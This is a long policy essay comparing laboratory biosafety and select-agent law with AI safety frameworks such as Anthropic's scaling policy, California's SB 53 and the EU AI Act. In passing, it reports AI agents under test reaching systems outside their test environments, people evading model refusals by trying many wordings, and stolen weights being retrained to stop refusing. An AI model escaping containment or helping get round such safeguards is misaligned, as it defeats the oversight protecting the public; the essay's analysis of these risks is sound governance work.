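Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, separated capability thresholds from ASL standards. A threshold, like a risk group, described what a model could do. A standard, like a biosafety level, described the required safeguards, divided into deployment and security measures. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards.

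Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out as confidently as it had for earlier models. Biosafety committees make similar choices when they assign a poorly understood virus to a higher containment level until they know more.

The separation still left out the middle step of the biosafety process, in which a committee examines the particular project before choosing a containment level. That step is why HIV can have three sets of precautions. Under version 2.0, crossing a threshold led directly to a fixed standard for the whole model. Anthropic could give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, but the policy still mainly classified models.

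Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It still tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and built the rest of the policy around published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. It dropped the earlier pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for this change is that if one company stops and its rivals continue, the most capable models may come from companies with weaker safeguards. But the change removes an important part of what Anthropic had borrowed from biosafety. A laboratory must meet the required biosafety level before starting work, even if another laboratory plans to do the same experiment with fewer precautions. Once competition can override that condition, outsiders can use the level to learn what the company intends to do,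 but they can't rely on it to know what the company will refuse to do.

The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also changed. Anthropic now uses two, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to produce known kinds of weapon, while CB-2 concerns help for experts and the development of novel weapons. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic applied safeguards equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly provide the kind of help CB-1 covers. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2.

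Both thresholds depend on "uplift", the difference between what people can do with the model and what they could do without it. This is harder to establish than a pathogen's fatality rate. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some of them with help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall improvement, but so few people in either group completed the full sequence that it could easily have missed one. The models seemed to help with some individual steps. The trial provides little evidence about newer models, and repeating it for every release would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore have to rely largely on tests of the model alone, and infer from them what a person could achieve with it.

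### Biosecurity data levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for the biological data that developers use to train AI models. They named the levels after biosafety levels (BSLs) but state that "there is no other relationship between the two systems", so BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 experiment.

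| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with activity logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Checks on the user's identity |
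| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than their known natural forms | Screening in advance |

Each level adds security measures to those of the level below, as in biosafety. From BDL-3 upwards, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which they bring their code. The data would stay inside, and only checked results could leave. If researchers train a model on highly hazardous data there, the system should stop them from exporting the model's raw weights, the numbers that make it up.

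The case for controlling data rests on a few early results. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, and of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left certain viral data out of training, and both models performed worse on tasks related to those viruses. Some of the researchers making this case later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting sequences it had not been trained on, and at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 could escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore reduces a model's abilities, but anyone who has the data can restore at least some of them. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the most sensitive new data need protection before they reach developers.

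The exact tiers are more speculative. The authors assume that to learn the most dangerous skills, a model needs data on what a virus does, such as how tightly its proteins bind to human cells. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach works generally, much of the danger could come from data in BDL-1, and the tiers would need revision.

The authors criticise earlier American research policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", because the standard is vague, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use the same phrase. They propose that an expert board turn the tiers into objective rules that name particular viral families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two laboratories could reasonably put the same dataset in different tiers.

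Support for the proposal is narrower than some reports suggest. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to the paper, they endorsed data controls in general. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an "entreaty" to prevent misuse, which the researchers endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar.

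The most obvious practical worry is that access controls would slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That answers part of the worry, but someone would still have to recognise the outbreak and lift the controls quickly. Early data are also valuable partly because nobody yet knows how serious an outbreak will become.

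### Containing a product that people use

In 2023, stepanlos drew the most direct lesson from biosafety, that AI companies should contain dangerous systems and not put them on the market. A laboratory studies Ebola virus with no plan to distribute it, and its precautions succeed if the virus never leaves. But a company usually trains a model so that many people can use it. Most of the danger from misuse comes through this access, so securing the developer's building would not prevent it.

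A company can keep the model on its own computers and send users only the answers, but those answers can be dangerous if someone asks for help with a weapon. The company must then rely on training the model to refuse, and on filters that check requests and responses. Engineers know much less about how these safeguards fail than about how laboratory barriers fail. An air filter stops particles for well-understood physical reasons, and microbes do not quickly adapt to exploit a gap in it. People who want to get past a refusal can try thousands of wordings and share the ones that work, so the safeguards may have weaknesses even when testers find none.

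The model itself can also breach containment. In 2026, AI agents under test at several developers reached computer systems outside their test environments. An agent that can run programs and use a network may find a route its developers overlooked while pursuing its assigned task. Biosafety specialists have little experience with this, since their barriers were built for organisms that do not plan.

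The best reply is that critics have compared the wrong things. A developer needs to contain the model weights, and the closest match for a laboratory's locked freezer is the security around them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. Copies can then spread too widely to recall, as an escaped pathogen can. On this view, user access is a separate matter, closer to deciding who may work in the laboratory and on what.

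This reply is largely right, but it shifts the comparison from biosafety to laboratory biosecurity. ASPR defines biosafety as protecting people from accidental exposure or release, and laboratory biosecurity as protecting dangerous materials from theft and deliberate misuse. Locks, background checks and records of who handled what are mainly biosecurity measures, as are most of the safeguards for model weights. Anthropic named its levels after those used in biosafety, but much of what they require is closer to biosecurity.

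Restricted access to AI models resembles the biosafety assessment more closely, because it can depend on the user and the task. Marshall and colleagues sort biological questions into three sets. They propose that models refuse the most dangerous questions, such as how to obtain a live high-risk pathogen, for all general users. Models should answer questions about certain risky research methods only for verified scientists, and ordinary biology questions for everyone. Experts wrote 542 prompts to test whether models do this. For general users, a model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144. A single model would thus have different precautions for different work, as a laboratory does with HIV.

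Others have proposed similar controls for specialised biological tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework in which a tool's risk determines who may use it. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes also requiring a biosafety certificate or similar assurance for the user's laboratory before granting access to a model with sufficiently dangerous biological capabilities. The proposal addresses accidents as well as deliberate attacks, since a careless but well-meaning laboratory could use a capable model to attempt work that it cannot do safely.

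All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. If a company publishes them, users can run the model on their own machines, and nobody can check who they are or what they ask. Even when models stay on a company's computers, a user refused by one company can try another or combine partial answers from several. Marshall and colleagues call this "safeguard arbitrage" and suggest that developers adopt a common minimum standard. A BSL-4 laboratory protects its neighbours from its own virus whatever other laboratories do, but one developer's refusal protects much less if a comparable model elsewhere will answer the same question.

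## How containment guidance becomes binding

No general American law requires laboratories to follow BMBL, the manual that sets out the biosafety levels. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the manual as advisory but says institutions often use it as the main source for their own policies. The manual becomes binding through other rules, including grant terms, the select-agent regulations, workplace-safety law and universities' internal rules. These cover different laboratories, so two teams doing the same experiment can have different legal duties.

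### Conditions on federal money

A federal agency can make guidance binding by writing it into the terms of a grant. If an institution accepts the grant and breaks the terms, the agency can withdraw funding or refuse it in future. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), some agencies make compliance with BMBL a condition of certain grants. NIH and some other agencies do the same with the NIH Guidelines.

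The NIH Guidelines extend to an institution's privately funded projects, but only cover recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A university team that engineers the tuberculosis bacterium has to follow them, but a team next door that grows the unmodified bacterium from a patient's sample does not. Many universities have their biosafety committees review both kinds of project, though the Congressional Research Service points out that they do so voluntarily. NIH's proposed replacement for the guidelines would cover both teams.

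The government can also change grant conditions quickly, whereas an agency cannot normally drop a regulation overnight. In May 2024, the White House science office issued a policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Agencies were to apply it through grant terms from 6 May 2025. The day before, the president signed an executive order giving the science office 120 days to revise or replace it. Two weeks later, the Congressional Research Service reported that NIH had withdrawn its instructions for carrying out the policy, although universities had already prepared for it. According to GAO, the health department is following its older policies alongside the order.

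### The select-agent rule on biosafety plans

The select-agent rules are regulations, so they apply whoever pays for the research. Their section on biosafety is 42 CFR 73.12, and the agriculture department has parallel rules for the agents it oversees. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Biosafety* section, every registered laboratory must write and carry out a biosafety plan that suits the risk of the agent and its intended use. The plan has to cover:

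- the hazards of each registered agent and the risks of the procedures that involve it
- the safeguards, such as protective clothing, biosafety cabinets and features of the building
- written procedures for disinfecting or destroying contaminated material by validated methods
- precautions against contamination where staff handle select agents and other agents in the same space

The laboratory must submit the plan when it registers, when it renews its registration, and whenever the government requests it. It must review the plan and test it with at least one drill every year. Records of each drill must describe any problems, what the laboratory did about them, and who took part. Anyone with access to Tier 1 agents must also join an occupational health programme.

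These duties all concern the plan. A single sentence sets the duty for containment itself: the procedures "must be sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". The regulation uses weaker language for BMBL and the NIH Guidelines, which a laboratory "should consider" when it develops its plan. In legal drafting, "must" normally creates a duty and "should" gives advice, so the regulation requires a result and leaves the laboratory to choose the method.

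The section does not assign a biosafety level to any agent, so a laboratory that grew live Ebola virus at BSL-3 would not break a rule requiring BSL-4. But it would almost certainly break the duty to contain the virus, and an inspector could use the manual to explain why.

The weak point of this design is that the section does not define "sufficient". It gives examples of what contributes to containment, such as the building's structure and how staff operate, but sets no acceptable rate of leaks or infections. Somebody has to decide, before anything has gone wrong, whether a particular set of precautions is good enough.

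### What an inspector can enforce

Some failures are easy to establish. An inspector can cite a laboratory that has no written plan, skipped its annual drill or cannot produce a validated method for treating its waste. An agent's escape is also good evidence that containment was insufficient.

A laboratory that departs from BMBL but has had no accident is a harder case. Under the regulation's wording, the departure alone is not a violation. The inspector has to conclude that it makes containment insufficient, and the laboratory can answer that its own arrangement works just as well. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance* (2017) in principle allows laboratories to use other comparable guidelines, and it does not change any regulatory requirement. But it warns on the same page that the programme inspects laboratories against the current versions of recognised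 standards, including BMBL.

Inspectors assess containment with standard checklists. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* explains that staff base these on the regulations, BMBL and the NIH Guidelines. The program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-3 Laboratories* includes an item on whether the laboratory has two self-closing doors in a row. The item appears beside the regulation's sentence about sufficient containment, and the inspector marks "No", "Yes" or "N/A". The program's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety*, which covers the yearly checks on BSL-3 laboratories, includes an item on whether someone has certified the ventilation system's filters. Section 73.12 does not mention doors or ventilation filters, so inspectors are using BMBL's recommendations to test whether a laboratory has met the legal duty.

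The programme's written advice goes further in places. The *Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance* states that laboratories "must use" the disinfectant concentrations and conditions prescribed by manufacturers, BMBL "or other government regulations", wording that counts BMBL, an advisory manual, as a regulation. It also states that BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories must send their exhaust air directly outside. Neither requirement is in section 73.12, and the guidance can't create either because it disclaims any power to add requirements.

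In theory, then, a laboratory with one door and a good engineering argument could win a dispute, but it has little reason to try. It needs the programme's approval to keep working with select agents, and repeated departures can lead to enforcement, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. Anderson-Samways and Acharya list adherence to the checklists among the things laboratories have to do, which describes how inspections work better than it describes the regulation. Inspectors still have to use some judgement when applying the checklists. A former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some situations do not clearly pass or fail an item, and that the inspection team often decides these together.

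Because inspectors use the current edition of BMBL, CDC and NIH can change what laboratories have to show by revising the manual. If the regulation had made BMBL binding by reference, the government would have had to name a particular edition and amend the regulation each time a new one came out. Using the current edition keeps inspections up to date, but it also lets the two agencies tighten a requirement in practice without the formal process for changing a regulation. For the sixth edition, CDC did invite comments by email, and the National Academy of Sciences ran a public meeting.

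### Workplace law and institutions' own rules

Workplace-safety law also binds private employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a standard on pathogens carried in blood, and UMBC's *Federal Biosafety Policies and Procedures*, a university's guide for its researchers, lists it as a federal standard alongside the advisory BMBL. Part of the OSHA standard makes some of BMBL's advice law for laboratories that grow or concentrate HIV or hepatitis B virus. These laboratories must keep their doors closed during the work, use biosafety cabinets or similar devices instead of an open bench, and have a biosafety manual.

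OSHA has no equivalent standard for pathogens in general. It can rely on every employer's broad duty to protect staff from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and it can cite BMBL as evidence that a hazard is recognised and that precautions exist. But it has to prove each case on its facts. OSHA's rules protect employees but not people living near a laboratory, and federal OSHA does not cover state and local government workers. Staff at a state university may therefore have no OSHA protection unless the state runs its own approved scheme.

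States can do more. California's workplace standard on diseases that spread through the air incorporates BMBL for laboratories, so the manual binds private employers in the state when their staff do work that could put such pathogens into the air.

Most researchers, however, probably encounter BMBL as a rule of their own institution. Texas A&M University-Commerce's *Biosafety Laboratory Manual Requirements* requires each laboratory to keep a manual containing the relevant sections of BMBL, the biosafety committee's approval letter and the last three years of inspection reports. Sam Houston State University's *Biosafety Level One/Two (BSL-1/2) Inspection Checklist* calls for yearly inspections and gives laboratories 30 days to correct deficiencies. A scientist who refuses to follow such rules may lose access to the laboratory, even if federal law does not impose them.

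Institutions often make the manual stricter and more specific when they adopt it. The National Academies' *Workshop Discussion* records a meeting on revising BMBL at which Paul Meechan, one of the manual's editors, said that several institutions and agencies had turned its general recommendations into more prescriptive guidance for their own fields. He saw no problem with this and thought that clinical laboratories had done it well. But an institution can waive the internal rules it writes, and if no grant or regulation requires them, nobody outside has the power to object.

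### Private laboratories with unlisted pathogens

These routes leave a gap. Suppose a company with no federal funding wants to grow drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria. BMBL recommends BSL-3 for this work because staff could inhale the bacteria. But the bacterium is not a select agent, so the company does not have to register or submit a biosafety plan. The NIH Guidelines do not apply because the company receives no NIH money. The company might need a permit to import a culture, and OSHA could act if it learned that workers were in danger. But except in states with stricter rules, no government official would routinely check the laboratory before the work began.

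The Congressional Research Service finds that federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. Its report cites a 2023 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that roughly a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States may take place in the private sector. Some of this work is regulated because it involves select agents, and nobody knows how much involves the kinds of experiment that most worry the government.

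The number of high-containment laboratories is also uncertain. In 2022, 187 institutions with BSL-3 laboratories and eight with BSL-4 laboratories were registered with the select-agent programme. Laboratories that hold no select agents don't need to register, so the true totals may be higher. In 2013, GAO reported that the United States had no national standards for designing, building or operating high-containment laboratories.

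Governments have mostly responded by encouraging oversight. The 2024 White House policy "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. The 2025 executive order went further by directing the science office to develop and carry out a strategy for research without federal funding, which previous policies had not covered. GAO and the government's biosecurity advisory board have recommended extending federal oversight to private research in some circumstances.

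Opponents of further rules reply that new requirements would raise costs, hold back innovation and push research to countries with looser oversight. These objections are reasonable against a long list of new procedures, but less convincing against a basic duty to contain dangerous pathogens, because a bacterium can escape as easily from a privately funded laboratory as from a publicly funded one.

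### Countries that put containment into law

The European Union's directive on biological agents applies to employers regardless of who funds them. A laboratory that deliberately works with an agent in group 2, 3 or 4 must use at least the containment level with the same number. A table in an annex lists the measures for each level. At level 3, for example, laboratories must filter the air they extract, but keeping the room at a lower pressure than its surroundings is only "recommended". Both measures are compulsory at level 4. Employers are expected to adopt recommended measures unless the risk assessment indicates otherwise, so laboratories still have some choice.

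Britain has two sets of rules. The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations (COSHH) follow the European model of minimum containment levels, and employers must notify the Health and Safety Executive before they first use an agent from group 2, 3 or 4. The Executive's inspectors can order a laboratory to stop work. Separate regulations cover the contained use of genetically modified organisms. They sort projects into four classes according to the containment the work needs, and a laboratory must have the regulator's consent before it starts work in class 3 or 4. Like American biosafety levels, these classes apply to the activity, but they are enforced by law.

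Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act generally requires an organisation to hold a federal licence to work with pathogens in risk groups 2, 3 and 4, and complying with the Canadian Biosafety Standard is a condition of that licence. The tuberculosis company in the earlier example would need a licence before it grew anything, and an inspector could cite the standard itself. The requirement also covers research on newly engineered pathogens, which is one reason Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the Canadian system particularly good, though probably still far from perfect.

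GAO compared the published rules and guidance of ten other G20 members with ten components of American practice, such as risk assessment, training and inventory management. Nine of the ten members had documents comparable to at least one component. GAO also found language comparable to most of the extra American precautions for high-risk agents and research in the documents of Australia, Canada and China. But it did not examine how far any country enforces its rules, and a laboratory may follow stricter practices than its national documents specify, so strict wording is not evidence that laboratories are safer.

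### Legal force and level of detail

The main argument for guidance is that laboratories can adapt it to their work. A single rule for HIV would be too strict for a hospital blood test or too lax for industrial production, and the European approach needs exceptions for such cases. Under section 73.12, a laboratory can adopt an unusual safeguard if that safeguard contains the agent, without waiting for an official to amend a table.

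BMBL's history is poor evidence for the claim, which supporters also make, that guidance is quicker to revise than law. CDC and NIH revise it "as needed" and do not review it continuously. They finished the fifth edition in 2009, began the sixth in mid-2015, and published it in 2020. In those eleven years, the European Commission replaced its whole legal list of agents. Agencies can revise guidance quickly, but they have no deadline for doing so, whereas the departments must review the select-agent list at least every two years.

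*Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (Sutton, 2009) is the evidence usually cited for what scientists who work under these rules prefer. Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech University, sent a survey to 509 lead researchers with biodefence funding in 2007 and 2008, and 198 replied. More than 93% agreed that the government should regulate select agents. Sutton reports that 41% preferred clear regulatory guidance to BMBL. Majorities wanted more specific training requirements, including 88% for biosafety levels and 61% for emergency response.

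Anderson-Samways and Acharya cautiously cite the survey as evidence that checklists have the advantage of clarity, noting that 41% is a minority and that the other respondents' views are unknown. They also take the complaint about being told only to do what is "appropriate" as a criticism of BMBL. But Sutton traces the word, in a footnote, to the select-agent regulations, which require people with access to have "appropriate" education, training or experience. The surveyed researchers were therefore asking for clearer training rules, and complaining partly about vague wording in binding law. The survey provides little evidence about whether they wanted the government to prescribe doors and ventilation.

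Sutton found that researchers worried more about accidentally breaking the rules than about injury or death at work. On a five-point scale, 64% chose 3 or higher for concern about a violation, while 84% chose 3 or lower for concern about injury. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because a 3 counts as worried in the first and unworried in the second. The survey is also nearly two decades old, and 61% of those contacted did not reply. Still, it suggests that vague duties burden researchers when a mistake could end their careers.

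The survey also shows that legal force and level of detail are separate choices. The regulation on training was vague even though it was binding, and BMBL gives very detailed advice about doors. Canada's standard is compulsory for licensed laboratories but states many requirements as results to achieve, which leaves some freedom over method. The American gap for private research exists because no general law requires every laboratory to contain what it works with, not because BMBL is flexible. Congress could pass such a law without turning the whole manual into regulation.

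### Frameworks that AI developers write

California's SB 53 requires a large developer of frontier AI models to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. "Large" here means annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things:

- how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and tests for them
- how it chooses safeguards and decides whether they are adequate
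- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it takes account of national, international and industry standards

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can sue the developer for not following the framework or for misleading the public about whether it does.

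SB 53 turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties. It resembles section 73.12, under which select-agent laboratories also write their own plans and must carry them out. But SB 53 has no counterpart to that section's requirement that containment be sufficient. A developer can set weak thresholds and modest safeguards and still comply, as long as its framework covers the required subjects and it does what it promised. The attorney general could act against a company for skipping a test in its framework, but not merely for choosing a test that was too easy.

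The EU AI Act is closer to the select-agent rule. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks and have adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not spell out how, so the European Commission arranged for a code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and AI companies, academics and campaign groups commented on it. Providers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act until formal European standards are available. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

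| | Select-agent rule | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the plan or framework | The laboratory | The developer | The developer, if it follows the code |
| Main outside guidance | BMBL and the NIH Guidelines | None specified, though the developer must explain how it uses existing standards | The code of practice |
| Standard for the safeguards | Sufficient to contain the agent | Whatever the developer's framework sets | Mitigation of systemic risks and adequate cybersecurity |
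| Departure from the guidance | Allowed if containment is still sufficient | Allowed | Allowed if the provider shows another adequate means |

Formally, the code has more legal weight than BMBL. A laboratory only has to "consider" BMBL, while an AI provider that rejects the code must justify its alternative. But the code is less specific. BMBL describes which doors and cabinets a laboratory should install. The code requires each provider to write a safety and security framework in which it defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's scrutiny.

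The main difference from biosafety is that an AI developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can often rewrite the document that requires it, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026. SB 53 would make a change to a legally required framework public, but would not prevent it. A company that wants to use BSL-2 for BSL-3 work cannot edit the biosafety manual to allow it. CDC and NIH, who write the biosafety manual, are public health agencies. They are not completely detached, since both run laboratories, but they do not profit when a laboratory finishes an experiment sooner. A select-agent laboratory can rewrite its own plan, but the new plan still has to be sufficient, and inspectors will compare it with a manual that the laboratory does not control.

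### Whether developers should write the rules

Defenders of company frameworks reply that developers know the most because they have built the models, seen the internal test results, and invented many of the safeguards. A government agency that wrote an AI equivalent of BMBL today might require methods that stop working within a year.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, and move towards more specific rules as knowledge improves.

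But Schuett and colleagues' argument does not support leaving companies to judge themselves, because they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Along with broad principles, they recommend close oversight by regulators and third parties, and urgent investment in regulators' expertise. SB 53 follows this approach in letting companies choose their methods, but it does much less to provide the oversight, because it does not require any official to find a company's framework adequate.

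The select-agent programme shows that regulators can assess a plan they did not write if their staff have the right expertise. Most laboratory personnel GAO interviewed said inspectors generally had appropriate expertise, and many inspectors hold doctorates in microbiology or related fields. But the two agencies found in 2015 and 2016 reviews that inspectors' skills and approaches varied, and many wanted more training. Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect hiring to be harder for AI, where governments have struggled to recruit talented staff.

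A duty modelled on "sufficient to contain" would also be harder to apply to AI. A biosafety inspector who doubts a laboratory's precautions can rely on decades of infection records and on physical tests of filters and air pressure. An AI regulator would have much less evidence about which safeguards work, and most of it would come from the companies under review. A law could still require adequate safeguards before officials know exactly which ones are adequate, as section 73.12 does for unfamiliar experiments. But until regulators can check a company's claims against independent test results and outside guidance, they would struggle to prove that any but the weakest frameworks were inadequate.

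## Legal duties that follow from listing

Risk groups classify microbes by how dangerous they are, whereas listing one as a select agent makes it unlawful to keep the microbe without the government's permission. A laboratory that holds a select agent takes on several duties, including having a biosafety plan, and can lose its permission if it neglects them.

### What Congress decided and what it left open

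The duties come from section 262a of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It tells the health secretary to list every biological agent and toxin with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". Congress did not name any pathogens. Instead, the secretary has to consider:

- how exposure affects human health
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people
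- whether drugs and vaccines against it exist and work
- anything else the secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups

The secretary must also consult other federal departments and scientific experts.

The first three criteria closely resemble the factors behind risk groups. But the secretary uses them to make a yes-or-no decision, and the statute has no formula for weighing them. The last criterion lets the secretary consider other factors, such as how easily someone could use an agent as a weapon. The two classifications can therefore treat HIV or the botulism bacterium differently without either being wrong.

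Congress was more specific about the consequences of a listing. The department must require registration, limit access to people with a legitimate need, have the Attorney General check their names against government databases, and set security requirements in proportion to the risk. It must also keep agents available for research and education. Officials can therefore change which microbes the duties apply to, but they cannot waive the duties, apart from some limited exemptions.

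### From application to certificate

Suppose a university laboratory wants to study *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague. The university first appoints a responsible official, a staff member with a legal duty to make sure it follows the rules. It then applies to CDC, because plague mainly threatens people. A laboratory that wanted only a livestock virus would apply to the Department of Agriculture. On the application form, the university lists which agents the laboratory wants, who will have access to them, what work they will do, and in which rooms.

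The FBI checks everyone who will have access to select agents. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the responsible official generates an identifying number for each person, who then fills in a form and two fingerprint cards. FBI staff search criminal, immigration and national security records. The university must refuse to give access to any "restricted person", a category in criminal law that includes unlawful drug users and people with serious convictions. If a federal agency reasonably suspects someone of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, the health secretary decides whether to limit or refuse their access. Anyone refused access can ask for a review, but the government may rely on evidence that is kept secret from them.

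The laboratory also needs an incident response plan and a security plan to prevent theft and unauthorised access. The responsible official keeps these and the biosafety plan up to date and trains the staff. Inspectors then visit, and the programme issues a certificate only after the laboratory has met all the requirements.

The certificate covers particular agents, rooms and projects, so a change to any of them may need further approval. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 960 approved amendments that required staff review. More than half changed the description of a project that the programme had already approved.

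Even with a certificate, the laboratory needs approval for each transfer of a culture, and the recipient must be registered for the agent. In 2024, the programme approved 231 transfers, and institutions cancelled 47 of them before shipping anything. The approval requirement is the step that most directly addresses Larry Wayne Harris's purchase of plague by mail.

### Duties while the laboratory holds the agent

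A registration usually lasts three years. Inspectors fully review the laboratory before each renewal and make at least one shorter visit in between, which may be unannounced. If they find a violation that threatens health or security, they can demand action before their final report. Otherwise, a laboratory with serious problems can join a supervised correction programme or fix the problems within 30 days.

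If the laboratory does neither, the programme can suspend all or part of its registration, or revoke it. The programme can also refer the laboratory to investigators, who may seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation under the U.S. Code. It passes possible crimes to the FBI.

Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Loss includes failing to account for a sample, even if someone later finds it in another freezer. Release includes a worker's exposure, such as through a needle injury, and an escape from the equipment that contains the agent. If a release threatens the public, the secretary must alert the health authorities and, if necessary, the public. If a theft, loss or release happens at a federal laboratory, the secretary must also notify two congressional committees within 72 hours.

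Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories are exempt because they often find a select agent by accident, in a sample from a sick patient. They must report the agent and then destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory, unless they want to register. The secretary can also exempt a laboratory for 30 days during a public health emergency, and can extend the exemption once by another 30 days.

The statute bars federal agencies from disclosing, in response to public records requests, which laboratory holds which agent or how the laboratory protects it. Agencies may publish totals, so the public can learn how many laboratories work with Ebola virus but often not which ones.

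### What Tier 1 adds

Tier 1 was partly an attempt to make the rules less burdensome. In his 2010 order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the president warned that "the cost and complexity of compliance" could discourage legitimate research. Agencies inspected the same laboratories under different rules, and the programme treated every listed agent as equally risky. Ranking the agents let the departments concentrate security on the most dangerous ones.

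Tier 1 laboratories need extra physical security, including several barriers between the public and the agent and an intruder detection system. Their incident plans must cover alarm system failure and explain how staff will report suspicious activity to the police. The security regulations, 42 CFR 73.11, also require laboratories to assess each person's suitability before giving them access, and to keep monitoring it. Colleagues must know how to report worrying behaviour.

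The suitability rules deal with a weakness in the FBI check, which can only find people with something on record. The Justice Department concluded that a scientist with authorised access at the Army's own biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although he died before any trial. Stephen Morse's review *Pathogen Security* (2015) describes how the investigation's findings led the Defense Department and the Army to impose their own, stricter programmes on military laboratories.

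At the end of 2024, only 14 entries on the list were in Tier 1, the top tier. But 119 of the 230 registered institutions had registered for at least one of them, so more than half had to meet the Tier 1 requirements.

### The programme's record

Of the 230 institutions, 36% are universities, 29% are state and local government laboratories, and 17% are companies. The table compares the Federal Select Agent Program's figures for 2023 and 2024.

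| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 197 | 196 |
| People with approved access | 8,599 | 8,902 |
| People refused access | 17 | 18 |
| Reports of theft | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 8 | 9 |
| Reports of release | 215 | 273 |
| Illnesses among laboratory workers after exposure | 1 | 0 |

Most of the reported losses were errors in record-keeping, such as a sample that someone had used up without updating the inventory.

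The definition of a release is broad and none of the 2024 releases made anyone ill, so the rise in releases is less alarming than it looks. Only 83 of the 273 reports came from registered institutions. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as a hospital laboratory that opened a patient's sample on an ordinary bench before anyone knew what it contained. Unregistered laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 876 people, compared with 69 at registered institutions. Most of the people exposed therefore worked in laboratories that did not know what they had, where licensing helps less.

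The Federal Select Agent Program also reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among workers and no known illness in the general public. This is a good record, though it depends partly on which strains are defined as select agents. It omits the researcher who died after working with the weakened plague strain KIM D27, because the program had excluded that strain from its rules.

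Some serious failures went unnoticed for years. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) describes a military laboratory that accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, and a private laboratory that repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a federal training centre from 2011 until the government discovered the shipments in 2016. In 2014, NIH found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of these incidents caused an infection, severe illness or death, but neither inspections nor inventories had detected them earlier.

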